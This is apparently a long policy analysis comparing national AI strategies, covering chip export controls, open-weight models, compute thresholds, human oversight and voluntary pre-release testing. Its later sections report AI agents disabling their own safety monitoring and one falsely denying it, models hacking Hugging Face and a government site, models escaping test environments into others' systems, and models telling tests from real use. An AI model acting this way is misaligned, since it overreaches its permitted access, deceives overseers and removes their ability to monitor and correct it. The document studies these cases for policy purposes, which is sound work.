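The same administration has also loosened controls. In January 2026 BIS began allowing sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China under certain conditions, and argued that this would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, though most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. This policy makes sense only if China's use of American chips is worth more to the United States than the lead the United States gives up. Officials can reconcile it with the November rule by arguing that the lead depends on newer chips, but enough older chips can do the same work with more electricity.

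### Open-weight models

The US Action Plan encourages American developers to release open-weight models, partly because such models could become global standards, but leaves the decision to each developer. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American focus on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, the plan's support for open-weight models would be more important.

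Promoting open weights makes sense only if their risks stay tolerable. AISI points out that users can remove a released model's safeguards. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

Open-weight models already show a worrying ability to hack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. In AISI's tests on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither completed the hardest network.

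In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits the question after "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures. He treats reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are finding and fixing flaws. That is a fair point about software that people can patch quickly, but it is less reassuring for hospital equipment or old industrial controllers. The disclosures also don't show how much of the danger came from open models, since attackers can misuse closed ones too.

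A good argument for the American policy is that it adds little risk while Chinese open models are stronger, because an attacker who can download Kimi gains nothing from a weaker American model. But this argument would fail if the policy succeeded and American open models took the lead. A government could set a limit in advance, for example by asking developers to withhold weights until defenders had used the four to seven months they now get from the gap to prepare.

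China's government supports open-source AI, and Chinese companies have released increasingly large models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, by far the most of any open-weight model at the time. Free release is a sensible way to gain users for a company with few foreign customers and too few chips to serve them, because others supply the computers. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. This is fairly good evidence for commoditisation, though token counts measure use, not profit.

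Beijing may want to keep control of some AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

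The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft strongly implies that China will have some technology worth withholding. The open-source provisions suggest that officials still expect to gain from wide use, but the licence requirement lets them block future releases if they no longer do.

### Domestic supercomputers and national models

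*Trends in AI Supercomputers* identifies xAI's Colossus as the leading machine of March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 megawatts (MW). The power needs of leading machines double every year, which implies about one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) by now and roughly 9 GW by mid-2030.

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan calls for up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is half as many as Colossus had in early 2025. The number of chips in leading machines has grown about 1.6 times a year, so if a gigafactory opened in early 2028, the leading machine would have

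200,000 × 1.6³ ≈ 820,000 chips,

or eight times as many. European developers could still train good models there, but probably not the largest ones. As with the UK's public computing target, the investment depends on useful work remaining possible some way behind the frontier.

Canada wants a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031 but has not specified its size, so nobody can yet judge whether it will lead the world. The government is more specific about commercial data centres, for which its partners have proposed 850 MW by 2030, which could later grow to 2.3 GW. The 850 MW is about 15 percent of what Canadian companies may need by then (5.5 GW), and less than a tenth of what a single leading machine would use if the trend continued.

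These facilities will also depend on other countries. Almost all the necessary chips are made outside Canada, and the government plans to "build-partner-buy" as appropriate. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) warns more generally that a model hosted at home may still need foreign chips, software tools and updates. Domestic ownership provides some protection, because a foreign government can block the next shipment of chips but would find it much harder to switch off chips already in Canada than to cut off a cloud service.

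Canada's computers would be useful under either forecast. If models become commodities, researchers and companies can use the computers to run downloaded models. South Korea's national model project is more vulnerable to that outcome, because a Korean model is harder to justify when a free foreign one is only three months behind the frontier.

The difficulty of the project's target, 95 percent of the leading models' performance, also depends heavily on the test. On Raschka's index, a model would need a score of about 350, which not even Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches. On Epoch AI's index, where Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record of 174, it would need about 165. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, would barely pass. If the Korean target requires anything like this, it is very ambitious. The project could still be worthwhile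 at 85 percent if it gave the country engineers who can build models and a fallback in case foreign companies withdrew theirs.

### Access for India and Kenya

Indian and Kenyan organisations can pay to use a closed model over the internet, buy or rent chips, or download open weights. An American company or the US government could cut off access to closed models at short notice. Access to chips depends partly on US licences, and the rules have been unstable. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put both countries in a middle tier with limits on chip imports. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May but did not repeal most of it until November 2026. Neither country is among the five that now face extra licensing. However, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added those five because it feared that chips would be diverted through them,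 and it could add more countries.

India has done more than Kenya to protect itself against losing access to foreign models. It subsidises access to tens of thousands of chips and funds Indian companies to train their own models, so losing foreign ones would set back its AI programme but not end it. Kenya also wants local models, but developers there would probably have to adapt foreign open-weight ones. Its plans to use AI in public services and farming therefore depend heavily on continued access to foreign models.

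Downloading model weights is an inexpensive way for a country to protect itself against losing access to advanced models. Barnett estimates that the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so a ministry could store a copy on an ordinary hard drive and run it on a small cluster. But the copy would soon be outdated, so Kenya would need assurance that good open models will continue to be released, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised.

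### Does talk of a race create one?

The US Action Plan's full title begins with *Winning the Race*, and its introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI. Critics argue that such language helps produce the race. In their account, one government announces that it must win, funds its companies and restricts its rival. The rival sees this as a threat and responds, and the first government cites the response as proof that it was right. Bareis and Katzenbach, whose research Tran discusses, argue more broadly that national strategies help bring about the kind of AI they describe.

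EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate after the United States announced the November chip rule. This fits the pattern, but the ministry was responding to a restriction on chips and would surely have objected whatever the United States had called it.

The main reply to the critics is that AI has commercial and military value, so governments and companies will compete for it even if every minister avoids the word "race". Moonshot and Anthropic, for example, compete for customers regardless of what national strategies contain.

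Whether language matters depends on what a government would do if it trusted its rival. Suppose that two governments can each race or slow down. Each gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and language changes nothing. If racing alone is worth only 2, a government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* should do the same when

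3*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/2.

A hostile speech that lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 would then be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

The value of racing alone depends on the same forecasts as the value of export controls. Racing alone is worth a lot if a lead is decisive and the winner can control its AI, but much less if the rival catches up within months or the winner might lose control of its systems. The evidence that the lag is short therefore weakens the case for racing, though automated research could change that.

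The two governments are still talking despite the race. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). Race language doesn't make cooperation impossible, but it probably makes it harder for either government to defend a concession at home, particularly one that slows its own companies first.

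## Which risks do the strategies expect, and what do their binding rules depend on?

The nine governments expect different harms from AI, and they have rules or programmes for only some of those harms. The table covers five risks and is based on each strategy and the main laws, codes and guidelines that accompany it. "Law" means a binding duty, "programme" means work the government does or pays for, such as testing, and "guidance" means advice or a voluntary code. A dash means that none of these documents singles out the risk.

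| Government | Discrimination | Misinformation and deepfakes | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | Programme, for fake evidence in court | Programme | Programme, including checks on DNA orders | Not named; research on controlling AI |
| European Union | Law, postponed | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| China | Law | Law | General cybersecurity law | Guidance | Guidance |
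| United Kingdom | General equality law | General online safety law | Programme | Programme | Programme |
| Canada | Rules for federal departments | Law promised | General model testing | General model testing | General model testing |
| Japan | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |
| South Korea | Law | Law | Programme | Programme | Law for the largest models; programme for agents |
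| India | Guidance | Law | Guidance | – | Guidance |
| Kenya | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | – | – |

Laws mostly deal with discrimination and misinformation, which many people have already experienced. For biological misuse and loss of control, most governments rely on testing or advice. The United States is unusual in moving away from the first two risks, as its Action Plan directs the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its framework for managing AI risk.

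Some of these measures depend very little on forecasts of AI development. The US plan requires federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This screening works the same way whether a would-be attacker got help from a frontier model, a small open-weight model or a textbook.

The final version of South Korea's AI Action Plan (2026) is more specific than most. It tasks the intelligence service with planning a platform to detect AI-enabled cyberattacks, and asks ministries to develop technology against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By the end of 2026, two agencies must also decide how to stop AI agents from malfunctioning, abusing their permissions or getting around policies. The plan also calls for a national superintelligence institute by then, which is meant to pursue something much more capable than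 the office automation and robots that the safeguards cover.

### How good is the evidence for loss of control?

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models extend to speculative future harms. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet those rules, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that they must assess. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes the Act as a law about present harms rather than speculative future ones, which is a fair description of its rules on hiring or credit but not of its rules for the most capable models.

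In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) checked the evidence behind that listing. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three authors rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory. For systems available up to mid-2025, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability.

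The studies were weakest on the third test. None scored high for realism, and a realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties might be too dangerous to run. The balance of evidence was slightly negative on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it.

Some later evidence comes from a deployed agent. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Australia now plans a law that would require independent assessments and incident reports. One break-in is far less serious than an AI system that nobody can stop, but it happened outside a laboratory, whereas the evidence in the earlier studies did not.

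### Legal duties that start at a number

The EU and South Korea both use *compute thresholds*, quantities of training compute above which a model falls under special legal duties.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

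South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets its line ten times higher. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a model must meet three conditions at once:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it represents the state of the art;
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The developer of such a model must manage risks throughout the model's life, update its risk assessments every quarter, and report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. The guidelines count a loss of control as a safety incident.

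The two laws use compute thresholds differently. In the EU, exceeding the threshold normally triggers the duties, but the Commission can also add smaller models. In South Korea, exceeding the threshold is required but does not trigger the duties by itself. If a small model turned out to be very dangerous, the Commission could bring it under the rules by a decision, whereas the Korean ministry would first need a change to the threshold.

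*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Korean law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. The Asia Business Daily reports that officials expected such models soon. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which would meet the law's compute criterion. Either the ministry thought Grok 4 failed one of the other two criteria, or it didn't accept an outside estimate of a figure xAI had not published.

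### What the thresholds assume

Both laws strongly imply that danger rises with training compute, and that someone can count the compute before the harm occurs.

The second assumption is fairly safe, because a developer chooses the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) in advance and can use the 6 × *N* × *D* rule before training starts. A model with 100 billion parameters stays below the EU threshold if trained on 10 trillion tokens, but crosses it at 17 trillion, with about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. Regulators still have to specify what counts towards the total.

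The first assumption is much weaker, for at least three reasons.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, a model that took *C* operations at the start will take

*C* / *a*^*t*

after *t* years. With *C* = 10²⁵ and *a* = 3, that is 10²⁵ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024, so on these numbers a developer could by August 2026 match a model that had only just crossed the line, using about a ninth of the compute and without triggering the presumption. The table shows the same calculation for the range of two- to sixfold yearly gains in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

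| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If efficiency triples every year, the required compute falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations when the Korean law took effect would need 10²⁵ by early 2028.

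Distillation makes the count less informative in another way. Suppose that a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, and a teacher model with 500 billion parameters writes a tenth of them. Then

- training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ operations;
- writing the teacher's tokens takes 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10²³ operations.

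The total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, about a ninth of the EU threshold. The Act's preamble says developers should include the compute they use to generate synthetic data, so the second item counts. It doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability came from that training. A student this size would normally be worse than its teacher at many tasks, but it could still be good at the task an attacker wants it for.

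Models also gain ability after training ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the same international report, find that improvements increasingly come from later refinement and from letting a model use more compute while it works on an answer. The EU counts refinement before release as training, but not the extra compute used when someone lets the finished model work on a problem for a hundred times as long. The Korean guidelines go a little further. A company can become responsible for someone else's model if it substantially changes the model or expands its use by changing the setting in which it runs, but only if the model already meets the three conditions.

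### Too many models, or too few?

A fixed threshold can miss capable models as algorithms improve and, at the same time, cover too many models as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶ (both 90 percent intervals). A moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

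Which of these errors matters more depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a fixed level of ability is enough to help someone build a biological weapon, that level stays dangerous however far the frontier moves, so the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the danger lies in abilities that nobody has seen before, it will mostly appear in the newest and largest models, so the threshold should rise. The EU's Act mixes the two approaches, defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models but setting a fixed threshold. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, 10²⁵ operations is now well under 1 percent of the compute used in the largest runs, and 10²⁶ is about 2 percent.

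*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objects that compute doesn't reliably predict risk and that the government should test deployed systems instead. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. They argue that regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, because it is cheap to measure, known early and hard for developers to avoid using. They don't think regulators should use it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

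Heim and Koessler have the better argument about where regulation should start. A regulator can't test every system, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test, and testing after deployment is too late for an open-weight model. But their defence of a first filter fits the EU's law better than South Korea's, because missing some models is acceptable only if the law has another way to catch them, and South Korea's has none.

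The threshold's usefulness also depends on the evaluations that follow it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer whose model crosses the threshold could run every required evaluation in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

The Korean government has promised at least a year without fines or investigations under its AI law, and fines will then be capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A company that can afford 10²⁶ operations would barely notice a fine this small, so the law depends on developers wanting to comply.

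### The EU's bet on 2027 and 2028

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or controlling a medical device, regardless of compute. They include requirements for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament (2026) had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Without standards, a company would have to guess what "appropriate accuracy" means for its product.

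That is a good reason for delay, and it implies no view that AI is harmless or slow. The new dates still depend on several things going well in the meantime:

- The standards must be finished by then. The Commission had first proposed tying the dates to the standards, with a final deadline, but the law as adopted simply fixes the dates.
- Existing laws on data protection, equality and product safety must handle the harm that occurs during the delay.
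- High-risk systems in late 2027 must still resemble the ones the standards committees have in mind.

The third condition looks the most likely to fail. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold over the 16 months. A standard for software that scores job applications may help little with an agent that writes the advertisement, searches for candidates, interviews them and drafts the contract. Employers may well adopt such agents slowly, and the standards would then stay relevant for longer.

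The delay also gives firms 16 more months to qualify systems for a permanent exemption. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives a firm with an old, flawed system a reason not to improve it.

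Legislators moved much faster on a harm they could already see. The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, after "nudification" apps had spread. It also kept the duty to mark AI-generated content almost on schedule, giving products already on the market four extra months, which ended on 2 December 2026. It did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk.

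### Can people follow what they oversee?

Human oversight is one of the postponed duties. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

This strongly implies that a trained person can tell when the AI is wrong, has time to check, and has enough authority to disagree. Time is often the first of these to run short. An official who must approve 200 decisions in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each.

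Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a set of breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them.

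A scan is also an easy case, because the radiologist can look at the same image as the AI. Someone supervising an agent that has taken 1,000 steps overnight would have to reconstruct what it did before judging whether it was right. As AI improves, its mistakes will probably become rarer and subtler, which will make it harder for people to stay alert.

The EU treats human oversight as one safeguard among several, but in South Korea it can decide whether the rules for sensitive uses apply at all. Eichen explains that a system generally escapes "high-impact" status if someone with the power to decide seriously examines its output and makes the final decision, though some sectors, such as medical devices, follow other criteria. An employer can therefore avoid these rules by putting a competent human in the loop. The guidelines exclude rubber-stamping, but outsiders can't easily tell a reviewer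 who sincerely tries and usually agrees with the system from one who has stopped reading its output.

In January 2026 the Korean government said that no domestic service was high-impact, though highly automated cars might qualify later. By November, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) was reporting criticism that the Act doesn't make clear who owes which duties. Critics also said it lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

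The EU has weakened a general duty that would have supported oversight. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the 2026 regulation, they need only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Users of high-risk systems will still have to choose competent overseers, but not before December 2027.

### China's rules start with the public

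China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. China's binding rules use no compute threshold. Under a 2024 technical standard for the tests, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The tests cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and inaccurate answers.

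These measures strongly imply that the main danger is what a model tells the public, and that officials can list the bad answers in advance. This was a reasonable way to regulate chatbots in 2023, but it is less suited to an agent that breaks into a computer using messages that are each harmless on their own.

Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Services must add a label that people can see or hear where content might mislead them, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label. The rule works as long as most convincing fakes come from companies that obey it, since someone running an open-weight model at home can leave out both labels.

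The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, covers a much broader range of risks, including the spread of knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons, the misuse of open models, and AI that escapes human control. It proposes grading risk by three factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, since a small model can still score high on all three. But the framework is not binding, and the Chinese government has not yet given developers a specific legal duty to prevent loss of control.

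The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. General laws on data and cybersecurity still apply, but a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research doesn't have to register it or put it through the tests. The exemption makes sense if harm begins when the public gets access, but not in a future like GO-Science's *Take-Off*, where the leading system acquires its dangerous goal during training.

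Other governments have left similar gaps. South Korea's law excludes companies that use AI internally for experiments and testing. The EU's Act generally exempts research before a model reaches the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers them. Under China's registration rules, a company that automated its AI research could clearly run the country's most capable model for months before having to tell anyone.

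## What must be true for voluntary testing and later correction to keep AI safe?

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it. The Trump administration relies instead on two voluntary arrangements from 2026: an executive order that invites developers to show models to the government, and an accord in which six companies promise to check themselves. The UK, Japan, India and Canada also have few binding rules aimed at frontier models. They count on existing regulators and on being able to correct problems once they appear.

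### The terms of the June order and the September accord

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as the Federal Register text sets out, gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

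- ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be following the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. Officials can't use the section to create a licensing or permit system, so a developer may release a model even if the test results are alarming.

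The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
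2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. He argued that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Super Intelligence Force is meant to put the accord into practice and may let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

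Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "in many ways a positive step". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. This is a good objection, because an outside auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls but needs an outside standard to judge whether those controls are strict enough. Financial auditors, for example, have accounting rules that their clients didn't write. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may help, but they would still be writing their own rules.

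Four layers may also protect people less than the number suggests. Suppose that each layer would miss one problem in five. If the misses were independent, all four would miss only

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or fewer than two problems in a thousand. But the upper layers depend heavily on what the internal controls record. If one problem in ten leaves no trace in those records, and nobody runs separate tests, at least 10 percent will get through however many people review them.

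For the order and the accord to keep people safe, four things must be true:

- Developers keep cooperating, even when it costs them money.
- Dangerous abilities show up in tests.
- Thirty days is long enough to find them and do something about them.
- Serious harm comes after release and not while a developer is using a model internally.

### Will developers keep cooperating?

Cooperation has a reasonable record so far. The UK set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India have since created their own. These institutes mostly need developers' consent to see a closed model before release. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US standards agency, NIST, access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's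 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026, before the order existed, because the model was so good at hacking. And much of what outsiders know about misbehaving AI agents comes from the companies that built them.

The incentives are getting worse, however. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion in its draft prospectus. The leading open-weight model was recently 93 days behind closed models, so a 30-day wait could use up about a third of a developer's lead over free competitors, unless the developer did other work on the model while waiting.

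At least one developer has reportedly already put speed ahead of security. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times investigation which found that staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The accord's internal team and board committee are meant to prevent this, but they can do so only if they can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a product.

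The government does have ways to pressure developers. An opinion article in the online magazine Persuasion says the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos. Anthropic then had to disable both models. This happened within weeks of an order that ruled out licensing. The threat of such action probably makes companies take a voluntary request more seriously. It could also discourage them from asking for tests, because they might expect to lose a product if the result is alarming.

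The accord's six signatories do not include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or China's Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. AISI could test Kimi without permission because anyone can download it, but because the weights were already public, nobody could withdraw the model. A compulsory American scheme would bring in Amazon but could not stop Moonshot from publishing its weights in China.

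### Can tests show what a model will do?

Tests are best at showing that a model *can* do something, because one success is enough. According to Persuasion, the head of the NSA confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, a danger that was obvious without a subtle experiment.

A model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The testers may have used poor prompts or given the model too little time or computing power. METR's examination of Mythos 5 could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

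The order's benchmarks also measure only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not be covered. This strongly implies that cyberattack is the danger most in need of government attention before release. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against outside threats. The accord is broader, but leaves the testing to companies and the evaluators they hire.

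It is harder to test what a model *tends* to do when nobody is attacking it or asking it to cause harm. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

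These cases partly support the voluntary approach, since OpenAI noticed them and told the public. But they can't show how many others went undetected, and an agent that weakens its own monitoring damages the accord's first layer, on which the other layers depend.

The newest evidence is from early December 2026, when AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. The international safety report had already warned that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. These findings make a clean test result less reassuring than it was a year ago, but tests are still useful because many dangerous abilities remain obvious.

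### Is 30 days long enough?

The NSA needed far less than a month to learn that Mythos could hack, but a month is much too short to repair everything such a model can break into. To address this, the order gives trusted partners early access and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the order in July. Hospitals and small utilities often take months to update their systems, so if a developer released a model to the public a week after its partners got it, the partners' head start would be of little use to anyone else.

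Thirty days is also short for finding rare misbehaviour. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and that testers see no failures in *n* independent runs. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*, they need

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

The table assumes that each run lasts ten hours and that testing continues day and night for the full 30 days, or 720 hours.

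| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Hours of agent time | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 42 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | about 4,200 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would have 100 failures a day. A frontier developer, and perhaps a government, could afford to run thousands of copies of an agent at once, but checking what they did is harder. All these numbers also depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in real use.

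### Harm before release

The fourth condition has already failed, because testing itself has put outsiders at risk. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

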